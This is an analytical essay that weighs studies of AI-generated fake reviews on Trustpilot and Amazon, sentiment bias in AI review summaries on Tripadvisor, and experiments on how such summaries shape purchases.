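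Readers value reviews less when they sound AI-written. After ChatGPT's release, flagged reviews received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon. To find out why, Knight and colleagues told some participants the truth about who had written a review and misled others. Participants rated a review lower if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. When they believed a person had written it, they rated AI-written and human-written reviews about the same.

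In a second experiment, the penalty largely disappeared when the researchers described a review as based on a verified experience. That suggests people's main worry about AI-written reviews is that they are made up.

A platform that bans AI wording therefore loses some genuine opinions, probably more often from people who find writing difficult. It also misses any paid reviewer who types the praise by hand.

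### Did new language models change Trustpilot's reviews?

Nobody can reliably identify individual machine-written reviews, so Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effect of such reviews on the whole body of reviews. They reasoned that if people use language models to fake reviews, the mix of reviews should shift soon after a better or cheaper model appears.

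They obtained 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, covering almost 137,000 companies, and listed ten dates when OpenAI released a model, cut a price, or did both. They then compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after, a sample of about 2.8 million reviews of 72,000 companies.

The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare verified and unverified reviews, assuming that people would rarely use AI to fake a verified review. About 40% of the reviews were unverified. These were about one star lower for the same company from the start, but the method measures only how the gap changes.

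After the ten dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The two groups had moved in parallel in the week before, as the method requires. The shift was largest three to five days after the date.

Almost all of this came from the four dates when OpenAI released a model without also cutting a price. For those releases, the rating fell by 0.032 stars and the one-star share rose by 0.70 percentage points. Price cuts alone had no detectable effect. Lerman and colleagues infer that people who fake reviews care more about a model's capabilities than its price. This is plausible, since even in 2023 a short review cost a fraction of a cent to generate.

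The researchers also measured how similar each company's reviews were to one another, because earlier work had found machine-written text to be more uniform. They turned each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close it was to the average for its group. Neither similarity nor length changed significantly. Good models may write varied reviews, or there may have been too few machine-written reviews to produce a detectable change.

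The researchers found one other possible sign of machine-written fakes. After model releases, bursts of 20 to 99 unverified reviews for one company in one day became slightly more likely relative to bursts of verified ones. But when the researchers analyzed each release separately, the increase was by far the largest around December 18, 2024. Most bursts of that size consist of verified reviews, often presumably because shops invite customers to post. If shops sent fewer invitations as Christmas approached, there would have been fewer verified bursts, and unverified ones would have seemed more common even if nothing about them had changed.

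The single-date results raise a more basic doubt about whether people generating fake reviews caused the rise in one-star reviews. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the cheapest text model on the list and well suited to producing short texts in bulk, yet the average one-star share did not rise in the following week. It rose by about one percentage point after the September release of o1-mini, which cost 20 times as much per word of input and was aimed mainly at mathematics and coding.

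Four release dates are also a small sample. The paper's margins of error treat companies as independent, but a widespread delivery problem or other event that annoyed customers of many companies in one of those weeks would shift the results for all of those companies in the same direction. Running the same comparison on randomly chosen dates would show how often shifts of this size occur without a new model.

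The analysis gives a day when a company got one review as much weight as a day when it got 200, so 0.34 points is not the change in the share of all Trustpilot's reviews. The average rating in the analysis before the dates was 3.76, while the average across individual reviews was 4.19.

### Attacks on rivals, or filtered self-praise?

Lerman and colleagues think the shift suggests that companies use AI more to attack rivals than to praise themselves. Their arguments are reasonable. Fake praise casts suspicion on the company that benefits, while an attack could come from any of several rivals. A believable complaint needs details, so a better model may help more with complaints than with praise. Meng and colleagues also found that people are bad at spotting fake negative reviews, which fits this interpretation. Posting an unverified review on Trustpilot costs almost nothing, as it did on Tripadvisor,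 where Mayzlin and colleagues found signs of attacks between neighboring hotels.

But the data contain only the reviews that survived Trustpilot's moderation, and the researchers acknowledge that this could distort the picture in two ways.

Self-praise may also have increased, with Trustpilot removing most of it. This is quite likely, because platforms catch a lot of self-praise. At Tripadvisor, positive reviews from people connected to the business made up 54% of the fraud detected in 2024. If so, the attacks would still be real, but we couldn't conclude that companies use AI mainly for attacks.

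Alternatively, there may have been no extra attacks. If a wave of machine-written praise made Trustpilot's filter stricter, the filter might also have removed five-star reviews it would normally have kept, some of them genuine. One-star reviews would then be a larger share of the reviews that remained.

Simple arithmetic can help show whether attack reviews were added or positive ones removed. For example, a company might have 100 unverified reviews, of which 40 give one star, 50 give five stars and ten fall in between.

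| | One star | Two to four stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| A rival adds ten one-star fakes | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| The filter removes ten five-star reviews | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% |

Added attacks and removed praise both raise the one-star share and lower the five-star share, but added attacks shrink the combined share of two-, three- and four-star reviews, while removed praise enlarges it. On Trustpilot, the five-star share fell by 0.46 points and the one-star share rose by only 0.34, so the combined share in the middle must have grown by about 0.12 points. The estimate from the four release dates is about 0.15 points. This favors removed praise only slightly, because none of the changes in two-, three- or four-star reviews was statistically significant.

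Counting reviews should be a more direct test, because attacks add one-star reviews. But Lerman and colleagues found that the numbers of unverified one-star and five-star reviews both fell very slightly relative to verified ones. The unverified and verified counts were already following different trends before the ten dates, so this test is inconclusive too.

The researchers' main reply to the moderation theory is that a general change in filtering should have affected every company, but the effect appeared only among those with the fewest and the most reviews. They suggest that a few bad reviews can badly hurt a small company, and that a large one has many customers for rivals to win. But in both groups, the fall in five-star reviews was statistically significant and the rise in one-star reviews was not. A filter for suspicious praise also needn't affect all companies equally, since it would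 remove the most reviews from the companies that buy the most.

Their better argument is that Trustpilot had no obvious reason to tighten its filter within days of an OpenAI release. The moderation theory therefore works only if a surge of fake praise set off the filter and the filter then removed more than that surge. Complaints from businesses are also evidence against the theory. MediaCat's *Trustpilot lifts a lid on fake reviews* describes an early transparency report in which 82% of the reviews that businesses flagged had one star and only 4% had five. Businesses tend to report criticism of themselves, which should make attacks less likely to stay up.

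Even if one-star reviews did increase, rivals may not have written them. Samantaray describes scammers on Google Maps who post fake one-star reviews and demand payment to remove them. Customers may also have used a new chatbot to write genuine complaints that they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to post.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Trustpilot's unverified reviews became slightly more negative after some of OpenAI's releases in 2024, but only weak evidence that companies were using AI to attack their rivals. Trustpilot could test the explanations properly by examining the reviews it removed. If removed five-star reviews surged after each release, fake praise had increased too. If many of them came from long-standing accounts with no links to other suspicious reviewers, the filter was probably removing genuine praise as well.

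## Do fake reviews count for more in a summary than in the star average?

Fake reviews probably count for more in a summary than in the star average, but the extra weight may be small. Almost all the evidence comes from Zhai and Ching, who argued in January 2026 that summarizers favor fake reviews without anyone intending it. They tested this on archived reviews, Amazon's own summaries and sales figures. The archived reviews support it best and the sales figures least.

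### Why repeated praise gains weight

Summarizers look for themes that many reviews share, and Zhai and Ching argue that fake reviews are especially likely to share themes. A customer who has used a kettle for a while may write about limescale or a cord that doesn't reach the socket. A paid reviewer with nothing specific to say praises general qualities, such as speed and looks. Paid reviewers also write more, because sellers ask them to, so they mention more themes but draw them from a smaller set.

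An exaggerated version of the earlier kettle example shows how this works. Suppose each of the 80 genuine reviews mentions two of 20 possible topics, spread evenly, so that every topic gets eight mentions. Each of the 20 fakes mentions three of the same six topics, all general merits, which brings those six to 18 mentions each and makes them the most prominent in the summary. The fakes are 20% of the reviews but supply more than half the mentions of each of these six topics. A leaking lid, with eight genuine mentions, may not appear in the summary at all. Real customers also write about general merits such as speed and looks, so the actual effect should be much weaker.

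Fake reviews can also change how favorably a summary describes each theme. Nearly all of them are positive, and they tend to be worded more warmly than genuine reviews with the same star rating.

### Tests on reviews labelled as fake

No outsider knows for certain which Amazon reviews are fake. Zhai and Ching used an archive compiled by Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers who watched the Facebook groups. They labelled a review as fake if it gave five stars, if the earlier network study had classified its product as a buyer of fake reviews, and if Feldman, Tosyali and Overgoor had classified its writer as a fake reviewer. Some labels must be wrong, but random mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, so they don't explain the differences that the researchers found:

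| | Labelled fake | All other reviews | Other five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 61 | 45 | 40 |
| Tone of the text, from 1 to 5 | 4.66 | Not given | 4.57 |
| Similarity within the group | 0.203 | 0.174 | 0.189 |
| Share that fall in a theme cluster | 50.35% | 41.74% | 44.09% |

A language model scored the tone. The last row covers products with more than 40 reviews, including more than 20 labelled fake. Software grouped reviews with similar meanings and left out those that fitted no group. Many theme extractors work this way, so a review outside every group would probably not affect a summary.

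The fairest comparison is with other five-star reviews, because satisfied customers tend to praise the same things whether or not anyone has paid them. That comparison gives a gap of about six percentage points, but the size of the gap depends on the software. When Zhai and Ching used a different model to represent the reviews' meaning, 66.92% of the fakes fell in a cluster, against 65.36% of other five-star reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

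The mix of reviews in the archive may also have exaggerated the gap. On the average product, about two thirds of the archived reviews were labelled fake. Software that looks for dense groups will find fakes more easily when there are that many, because each one has more others to cluster with.

### From 20% to 23%, or perhaps 32%

The kettle has 20 fake and 80 genuine reviews. At the rates in the table, about 10 of the fakes and 33 of the genuine reviews would fall in clusters, so fakes would make up about 23% of the reviews the summary draws on. By the simplified formula used earlier, the summary would read like that of a 4.15-star kettle, while the star average including the fakes is 4.12. The clustering rates come from the researchers' imitation of theme extraction with open-source software, and Amazon's system may produce different ones.

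The calculation also gives equal weight to a review that mentions one theme and a review that mentions four, although a summarizer may count the second four times. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft from April, counted theme mentions instead. They checked whether each archived review contained the phrase for any theme Amazon displayed for that product, or a sentence with a similar meaning. On average, a fake review mentioned 0.40 of Amazon's themes and a genuine review mentioned 0.21. They repeated the count with themes from two open-source extractors, BERTopic and Top2Vec.

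Applied to the kettle, the different methods give these results:

| Method | Rate for a fake | Rate for a genuine review | Fakes' share of the total | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain star average | 1 | 1 | 20% | 4.12 |
| Clusters, second model of meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 | 21% | 4.13 |
| Clusters, first model of meaning | 0.50 | 0.42 | 23% | 4.15 |
| Mentions of BERTopic's themes | 0.71 | 0.53 | 25% | 4.18 |
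| Mentions of Top2Vec's themes | 0.18 | 0.10 | 31% | 4.24 |
| Mentions of Amazon's themes | 0.40 | 0.21 | 32% | 4.25 |

The last row is probably closest to what Amazon does, because it uses Amazon's themes and counts every mention. The objection about the mix also applies less to it, because fakes averaged 18% of the archived reviews for the products it covers. But the researchers still had to guess which reviews Amazon's software would match to each theme.

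Much of the extra weight fake reviews get in a summary comes from their length. In the April data, they mentioned 55% more of Amazon's themes than genuine five-star reviews did, but they were also a third longer, so they mentioned only about 17% more per word. A long genuine review gets much the same extra weight.

Ratings without text may matter more than any of this, because they count only toward the star average and sellers who buy fake reviews ask for text. Suppose only half of the kettle's 80 genuine customers wrote anything. The fakes would then be 20 of the 60 written reviews, or 33%, even if they mentioned no more themes than the genuine ones. With the cluster rates of 50.35% and 41.74%, their share would rise to about 38%.

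### What Amazon's own summaries show

Zhai and Ching tested Amazon's real system by collecting data on 16,921 products on September 29, 2025. They took the products from the first seven pages of Amazon results for 163 popular search terms. For each product, they added up the mention counts that Amazon displays for its themes and divided the total by the number of reviews.

They call the result a coverage ratio and describe it as the percentage of reviews that the summary represents. But a review counts once for each theme it mentions, so a ratio of 0.74 could come from 74 in every 100 reviews mentioning one theme each, or from about 25 mentioning three each.

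The researchers couldn't tell which of these reviews were fake, so they looked for products likely to have more or fewer fakes. Amazon itself sold about 30% of the products, and earlier research suggests it very rarely buys fake reviews. They also used letter grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of a product's reviews. They treated products with a C, D or F as suspect, which came to 1,888 products, or about 11% of those with grades.

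The coverage ratio was 0.74 for suspect products and 0.40 for the rest. It was 0.33 for products sold by Amazon and 0.45 for those from other sellers. These figures fit the theory, but they are evidence for it only if genuine customers mention as many themes on suspect products as on others. Zhai and Ching state this assumption in the April draft.

The comparison is partly circular because RateBud's grades take account of the quality of the review text, along with the seller's reputation, the mix of star ratings, the reviewers' credibility and the timing of reviews. If repetitive praise lowers a product's grade, suspect products will have repetitive reviews simply because of how the grades are calculated. The comparison between Amazon and other sellers avoids this problem, and its gap is much smaller.

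The grades may also measure something other than fraud, because RateBud says its AI assesses "overall product quality" as well as fake reviews. RateBud is a commercial service. In a reply on Mozilla's user-ratings page, *Ocene za RateBud*, its developer acknowledged taking part in Amazon's affiliate program, which pays websites for sending buyers to Amazon. Other checkers can disagree with RateBud. Colonie Library's *Saying Goodbye to Fakespot* compares several on one suspicious smartwatch. RateBud and Fakespot, which has since closed, both gave it a D, while Null Fake detected no fakes and gave it an A.

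The number of reviews could distort the ratio too. Amazon shows a summary only when enough reviews share a theme, so a product with 30 reviews may need a large fraction of them to share one, while a product with 10,000 can qualify with a tiny fraction. If suspect products tend to have fewer reviews, those with summaries will have high ratios even without fraud. Zhai and Ching plotted mentions against the total number of reviews and found that suspect products mostly lay above the trend line for the others. But the plot runs to a million reviews, so it shows little about products with a few dozen.

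The researchers dealt better with some other objections. Amazon displays at most eight themes, which could lower the ratio for popular products with more than eight. But among products with fewer than eight, the ratio was still 0.55 for suspect products and 0.31 for the rest. When the researchers compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results, the difference associated with a suspect grade fell from 0.33 to 0.22.

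Even so, the difference looks too large for fakes alone to explain. In the April data, a fake review mentions about 1.9 times as many of Amazon's themes as a genuine one, and suspect products have nearly 1.9 times as many mentions per review as other products. If fakes were the only cause, about 96% of the reviews on suspect products would have to be fake, and none of those on other products. After the adjustment for category and search page, more than half of the reviews on suspect products would still have to be fake. Some other difference between the products must contribute, unless Amazon's software finds a much larger gap in theme mentions between fake and genuine reviews than the researchers' software did.

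### Are the summaries too positive?

If fake reviews count for more in the summary, the summary of a suspect product should be more positive than its star rating would predict. Zhai and Ching scored each theme's label as 1, 0 or −1 and took the average. They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to read each summary paragraph and estimate the product's quality from 1 to 5. They then compared products that were in the same category, appeared on the same page of results, and had similar average ratings, spreads of ratings, shares of five-star reviews and numbers of reviews.

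The summary paragraphs for suspect products scored about 0.1 stars higher than those for other products not sold by Amazon. The suspect products' theme scores were 0.04 higher. For products with eight themes, that is equivalent to one product in three having a single theme one step better, such as green instead of grey. The paragraphs for products sold by Amazon scored about 0.07 stars lower than those for products from other sellers.

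A difference of 0.1 stars is believable, since the estimates of the fakes' extra weight in the kettle example raised the implied rating by 0.01 to 0.13 stars. But this test doesn't show that fakes count for more, because their text is more positive than their stars suggest and would make a summary more positive even if every review had equal weight.

The researchers also tested products that the earlier network study, rather than RateBud, had classified as buyers of fake reviews. Their summaries scored only about 0.03 stars higher than expected. Zhai and Ching had anticipated a weaker result because Amazon had removed about 36% of those products' fake reviews by 2023, and the products still on sale in 2025 were probably the better ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but the clearest results still come from RateBud's grades, which are the hardest evidence to interpret.

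### Why the gap disappears for expensive products

Amazon-sold products may differ from others in many ways besides fraud. To test whether fraud matters, Zhai and Ching repeated the comparison using only products above a certain price, then raised that price step by step. They reasoned that refunds make it costly to fake reviews of expensive products, so the gap should disappear at high prices if fakes cause it. Above about $100, they could no longer detect a difference in tone between the summaries of Amazon-sold and other products. The difference in theme coverage also appeared only among fairly cheap products.

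More than a quarter of the products cost over $100, so a lack of data probably isn't the reason. This is one of the study's better tests because many other possible causes, such as a general difference in how Amazon summarizes its own products, should affect expensive goods too.

However, by the earlier cost formula, a higher price doesn't in itself make fraud less profitable. Products in the Facebook groups also cost slightly more than others in the same search results. Fakespot's founder, Saoud Khalifah, has said that the main buyers of fake reviews sell products for about $15 to $40, which gives Zhai and Ching some direct support. But those prices may be low because unknown brands mostly sell cheap goods.

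Differences in brand could therefore also explain the result. Among cheap kettles, Amazon may stock familiar brands while other sellers offer unfamiliar ones, but most expensive kettles may come from familiar brands whoever sells them. The products, and so their reviews, would then differ less as prices rose. The price test also dropped the controls for category and search page, and it compared Amazon-sold products with others, so it doesn't show that the RateBud grades are accurate.

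### Did summaries help suspect products sell?

Zhai and Ching obtained sales ranks from 2022 to 2024 for about 70% of the products and ran a difference-in-differences analysis around the August 2023 launch. They report that suspect products' sales rank improved by about 20% and that Amazon-sold products' rank worsened by about 10%. Both changes are relative to other products, so sales of Amazon-sold products didn't necessarily fall.

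The table shows their estimates as percentages, using the version that matches products by category and search page. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Relative change in sales rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-sold | 11% worse | 1% to 22% worse |
| Grades C, D and F | 20% better | 6% to 33% better |
| Grades D and F only | 18% worse | 34% better to 111% worse |
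| Sold by Amazon all of the time, compared with never | 71% worse | 53% to 92% worse |

The result for suspect products depends on those with a C, which are about 70% of the group. RateBud labels a C "Good", and Zhai and Ching call the grade somewhat ambiguous. When they counted only D and F as suspect, the estimate changed direction. They describe this result as largely consistent with the main one, which overstates the agreement. But there were so few D and F products that the estimate's range includes a large improvement, so this result doesn't refute the main one. Still, if fake reviews were the cause, the products with the worst grades should have provided the clearest evidence.

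For the last row, the researchers also measured how much of the time Amazon was a product's main seller, since other sellers sometimes replace it. The estimated effect then became so large that it is hard to believe a summary above the reviews caused it. Products that Amazon had sold continuously may have been older and losing sales for other reasons.

The way the researchers chose products could produce both main results even if summaries had no effect. They took products from 2025 search results and traced them back to 2022. The first seven pages would include a little-known kettle whose sales had grown by 2025, but not one whose sales had collapsed. A famous kettle sold by Amazon might still appear after a slow decline. The sample would then contain too many rising products from small sellers, so small sellers' sales would seem to improve relative to Amazon's.

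RateBud's grades could add to the problem. They depend partly on how fast reviews arrive, and a product whose sales take off also collects reviews quickly. Some products may therefore look suspect because their sales were growing.

Zhai and Ching respond mainly with an event study, which estimates the difference between the groups month by month. They found no significant difference in trend in the six months before the launch, and a significant break afterwards. Products that had been rising steadily for years should have shown a trend before the launch too.

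This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out a slow trend. If suspect products had improved by 2% a month over the 23 months plotted, their average rank after the launch would have been about 20% better than before it. Over the six months before the launch, they would have improved by only about 10%. The main estimate has a standard error of almost 9%, so the researchers could easily have missed a change of that size. A sudden change at the launch would be better evidence, but Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon first showed the summaries only to some mobile shoppers in the United States. Any effect on sales should have grown as more shoppers saw them, which makes it harder to distinguish from a trend.

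Matching products by category and search page makes the groups more similar, but it uses the same 2025 search results that created the problem. The researchers didn't apply the price test to sales. They argue that expensive products could lose sales to cheaper rivals with biased summaries even if their own summaries are unbiased. That is true, but the sales result still lacks the check that best supports their findings about summaries.

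A stronger test would follow every product on a list drawn up before August 2023, including those that later disappeared from search results. The network study provides such a list of suspected buyers of fake reviews, but Zhai and Ching don't report a sales test that uses it. For now, the sales result is only weak evidence that summaries reward fraud.

### Would a better theme extractor help?

Zhai and Ching say that making current summarizers more accurate would only worsen the bias, which they attribute to the software's goal. A theme extractor is supposed to find what many reviews have in common, and fake reviews have more in common than genuine ones. A better extractor would group "heats fast" and "boils in no time" under speed, a connection a crude one might miss, and so would count more of the fakes. Better sentiment scoring would also detect more of the fakes' extra warmth.

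The researchers didn't test this claim directly, and their results don't clearly support it. With their second model for representing meaning, which was more specialized in recognizing similar texts, the share of fake reviews that fell into clusters rose by 17 percentage points and the share of genuine reviews rose by 21, so the gap narrowed. Genuine customers phrase things in more varied ways, so their reviews may gain more from software that recognizes different wordings of the same complaint. If an extractor found a theme in every review, fakes would gain nothing from being more likely to fall in a cluster, though they could still gain by mentioning more themes.

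Whether better software favors fake reviews therefore depends on what it gets better at. It would favor them if it got better at ignoring unusual remarks, but might not if it got better at finding themes in unusual wording. Software with either improvement still wouldn't identify which reviews were fake, so Zhai and Ching are right that accuracy alone won't solve the problem.

### Replications and Amazon's position

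No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The April draft repeats most of the January results, but it comes from the same researchers and covers nearly the same products. Its sales estimate also changes direction when only D and F count as suspect, as it did in January.

Amazon doesn't seem to have replied to the study either. When it launched the summaries, it told Fortune that they used only its "trusted review corpus" from verified purchases. Amazon also says it analyzes all reviews before posting them. Neither statement addresses the argument, which is about fake reviews that get past these checks, often with a verified purchase.

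Outsiders may find the study hard to repeat. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reports that Amazon's safeguards against unauthorized data collection sometimes block genuine customers. These safeguards could also stop researchers from gathering thousands of product pages. Amazon could settle the main question itself, because it knows which reviews it later deleted as fake and presumably which themes each one mentioned. It could regenerate old summaries without those reviews and measure how much the themes and labels changed.

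## Do summaries misstate genuine reviews, and do buyers follow them?

A summary can misrepresent customers even when every review is genuine. It may soften complaints or give a whole sentence to one that hardly anyone made. Researchers and journalists report both faults, but the best-known measurements don't show how common either is. The evidence that summaries affect what people buy is better, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

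### Are Tripadvisor's summaries too kind?

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, collected the AI summaries of 905 Tripadvisor hotels in 21 large US cities in November 2025, along with 96,630 reviews from the previous 12 months. They scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

The gap was largest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank toward zero near five stars. It reached 0.45 for poorly rated hotels, and was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training makes language models tend to sound positive, and that the models default to this tone when they have few reviews to summarize.

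The trouble is the scoring program, VADER. It looks up each word in a dictionary that gives favorable words positive points and unfavorable words negative points. After some adjustments, for instance for "not" and "very", it adds up the points to get a total *x* and converts that to a score:

*x* / √(*x*² + 15)

If a typical favorable word is worth 2 points, a text with one such word scores 0.46, a text with five scores 0.93 and a text with ten scores 0.98. After the first few favorable words, more praise hardly changes the score. A polished paragraph that praises the staff, rooms, breakfast and location will score close to 1, while a review that says only "clean and friendly" will score much lower, even if the guest was just as satisfied.

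Mixed opinions create a bigger distortion. Suppose every guest uses five words worth 2 points each, all favorable or all unfavorable, and the summary uses ten such words in exactly the same proportions as the guests:

| Share of guests who are favorable | Average score of the reviews | Score of the summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
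| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These summaries are perfectly proportionate, but most look too positive. When 70% of guests are happy, the unhappy 30% greatly lower the average score of the reviews. In the summary, favorable words outnumber unfavorable ones, so the sentiment tool VADER scores it near the maximum.

The gap in the second row is 0.23, the same as in the real data, but this is partly luck because the example is invented. The pattern matters more than the exact number: the gap is small for hotels that everyone likes, grows as opinions become more mixed, and disappears when they are evenly divided. Quan and Shen found a similar curve, so their result for poorly rated hotels is roughly what VADER would produce from faithful summaries. They also found that summaries make hotels look more alike, which would happen with VADER too because it scores most summaries close to 1.

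The study's best support for a real slant is that hotels with fewer reviews had larger gaps, which the formula doesn't obviously explain.

Quan and Shen list their use of VADER as a limitation. They found that the gap held across cities and price tiers and over a shorter period, but these checks would not reveal a fault in the scoring. A better test would be to join random sentences from each hotel's reviews into a text as long as the hotel's summary, then score that text as a whole. If these texts also averaged about 0.94, the summaries would be no more favorable than the reviews. If they averaged 0.80, most of the gap would be real.

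People could also read only the summary and guess the hotel's star rating. Zhai and Ching had a language model make similar guesses from Amazon's summaries, but used them to compare suspect products with others, so their results don't show whether summaries are too positive in general.

### Rare complaints in Amazon's summaries

Amazon's early summaries sometimes erred in the other direction, by overstating rare complaints. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) reports that Bloomberg checked dozens of them. One summary said that some reviewers were disappointed with the smell of a pack of tennis balls, but only seven reviews mentioned an odor, and the product had 4.7 stars from more than 4,300 ratings. Another warned of rusting lids on mason jars, which had more than 3,000 ratings but only 16 customer reports of the problem. Other summaries left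 out critical feedback altogether.

Many of those ratings would have had no text, so the complaints made up a larger share of the written reviews than of all ratings. A shopper might also want to know about rust even if few people mention it. But shoppers couldn't tell from the wording how few people had complained, and had to tap the theme to find out. These examples are three years old, and Amazon may have changed its system since then.

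### The UC San Diego study

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models change the tone of what they summarize. The models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Another language model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

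This figure says little about the summaries that shops display. Each summary in the study condensed a single review, not hundreds, and the average includes the news interviews. An earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports the Amazon reviews separately for four models:

| Model | More favorable than the review | Less favorable | Total changed |
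|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 34.5% |

None of the models made reviews much more positive overall, and Phi-3-mini made them considerably more negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral. But because positive reviews are several times as common as negative ones on Amazon, a model that changes similar numbers in each direction is more likely to soften a given negative review than to tone down a given positive one. So the results fit the idea that summaries soften complaints, though they don't show that summaries are too positive on average.

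The researchers had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were therefore about 60% more likely to say they would buy. The figure in the paper's abstract, "32% more likely", is actually the difference in percentage points.

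The researchers picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. The test therefore shows that buyers respond when a summary reverses a review, but it doesn't show that ordinary summaries have an effect this large. In the earlier version of the paper, the four models turned a negative review into a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. If only those summaries mattered, and each raised purchase intentions by 32 points, the average increase across all reviews would be about half a point.

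Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the reviews. The 60% comes from a separate test in which models had to judge whether news stories were true.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5-turbo came out in 2023, and most of the others are small open models. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from late 2026, which probably make fewer gross errors of tone. Quan and Shen's data are newer and come from summaries that real travelers saw, but we can't tell whether the problem has gone away without a better way to score those summaries.

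### Do summaries change what people buy?

Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, ran a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. Summaries increased users' purchase rate and shifted their effort from detailed reviews to looking at more hotels. Summaries raised orders most when they offered something the human reviews didn't already make obvious. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the gain in bookings may be small, but the experiment is valuable because it measured how real customers changed their browsing as well as their purchases.

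Wang and Wang compared Amazon products with and without summaries and estimate that a summary raised a product's sales by about 16%. Their margin of error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 23%. The estimate fell to about 13% when they matched each product that had a summary with similar products that didn't.

Wang and Wang ran the same analysis on clicks as a check. Shoppers click on a product before they see its summary, so a summary shouldn't directly affect clicks. If Amazon had given summaries to products that were already becoming more popular, clicks should have risen along with sales. They found no significant change in clicks, and their margin of error makes an increase of more than about 5% unlikely. This partly answers the earlier concern about how Amazon chose which products got summaries.

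But the result is somewhat doubtful, because products that sell more tend to move up in Amazon's search results, which should eventually bring more clicks. Amazon doesn't publish sales or clicks, so the researchers presumably relied on estimates of both.

The 16% may also overstate how much summaries increase shopping overall. If a shopper chooses a kettle with a summary over one without, the first kettle's sales rise and the second's fall, and the method counts both changes toward the effect. This hardly matters to an individual seller, since a sale taken from a rival is worth as much as any other.

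The effect of a summary on sales depended on how many reviews a product was gaining. Wang and Wang's formula implies that a summary raised sales by about 38% for a product that gained no reviews in a given month and by only 7% for one that gained about 390, and that the effect grew again for products that gained many more. Wang and Wang had expected this U shape. They argue that a summary saves the most effort when there are too many reviews to read, and that with a moderate number shoppers may notice where the summary and the reviews disagree. The exact percentages are doubtful because sales generate reviews. But if summaries do matter most for products with few new reviews, their effect is largest where a handful of fakes can make up much of the recent text.

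### Which goods do summaries affect most?

Wang and Wang estimate that summaries raised sales by about 18% for search goods, which buyers can judge in advance from facts such as size or battery life, and 10% for experience goods, which they have to try. Buyers can tell more easily from a short list of features whether a cable is long enough than whether a novel is enjoyable. But the evidence for a difference is borderline (*p* = 0.058).

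Shopifreaks' *AI now decides which product reviews shoppers see and how they read* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on studies that found a similar split. Summaries made people more inclined to buy electronics and appliances but made no difference for restaurants and hotels. The hotel finding conflicts with the Trip.com experiment, where summaries increased hotel purchases. The experiment deserves more weight because its result comes from actual bookings. Summaries probably affect both kinds of goods, but somewhat more when buyers can compare them feature by feature.

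Summaries may also help people choose well. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, used a natural experiment on review platforms and linked summaries to fewer unsatisfactory experiences, with improvements in rooms, value, noise and service. If summaries mostly hid the faults of bad hotels, more guests should have been disappointed. Fewer complaints could also mean that guests review differently once a summary exists. The study is still a reason to doubt that summaries mislead buyers on balance, although a seller who distorts a summary could benefit even if summaries usually help buyers.

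### The first thing people read

A shop can put its summary above or below the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used an experiment with 278 people in the United States to test whether the order matters. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other source.

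The researchers took real Amazon summaries and reworded them by hand, so that each had a favorable and an unfavorable version covering the same features. The table shows how far each version moved participants' attitudes in its own direction, calculated from the published estimates for someone with an average earlier rating:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
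| Favorable summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Unfavorable summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

Participants' stated willingness to buy the product followed the same pattern. Summaries had about twice as much influence when people read them first, which is how Amazon presents them. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary.

Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between the influence of summaries and reviews, though they had expected summaries to influence people more. When the two conflicted, people moved further toward the reviews than toward the summary, which was also the opposite of what the researchers expected. After people read a summary that contradicted the reviews, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same, compared with only 23% after they read reviews that contradicted the summary. A buyer misled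 by a summary can therefore largely recover by reading as few as four genuine reviews.

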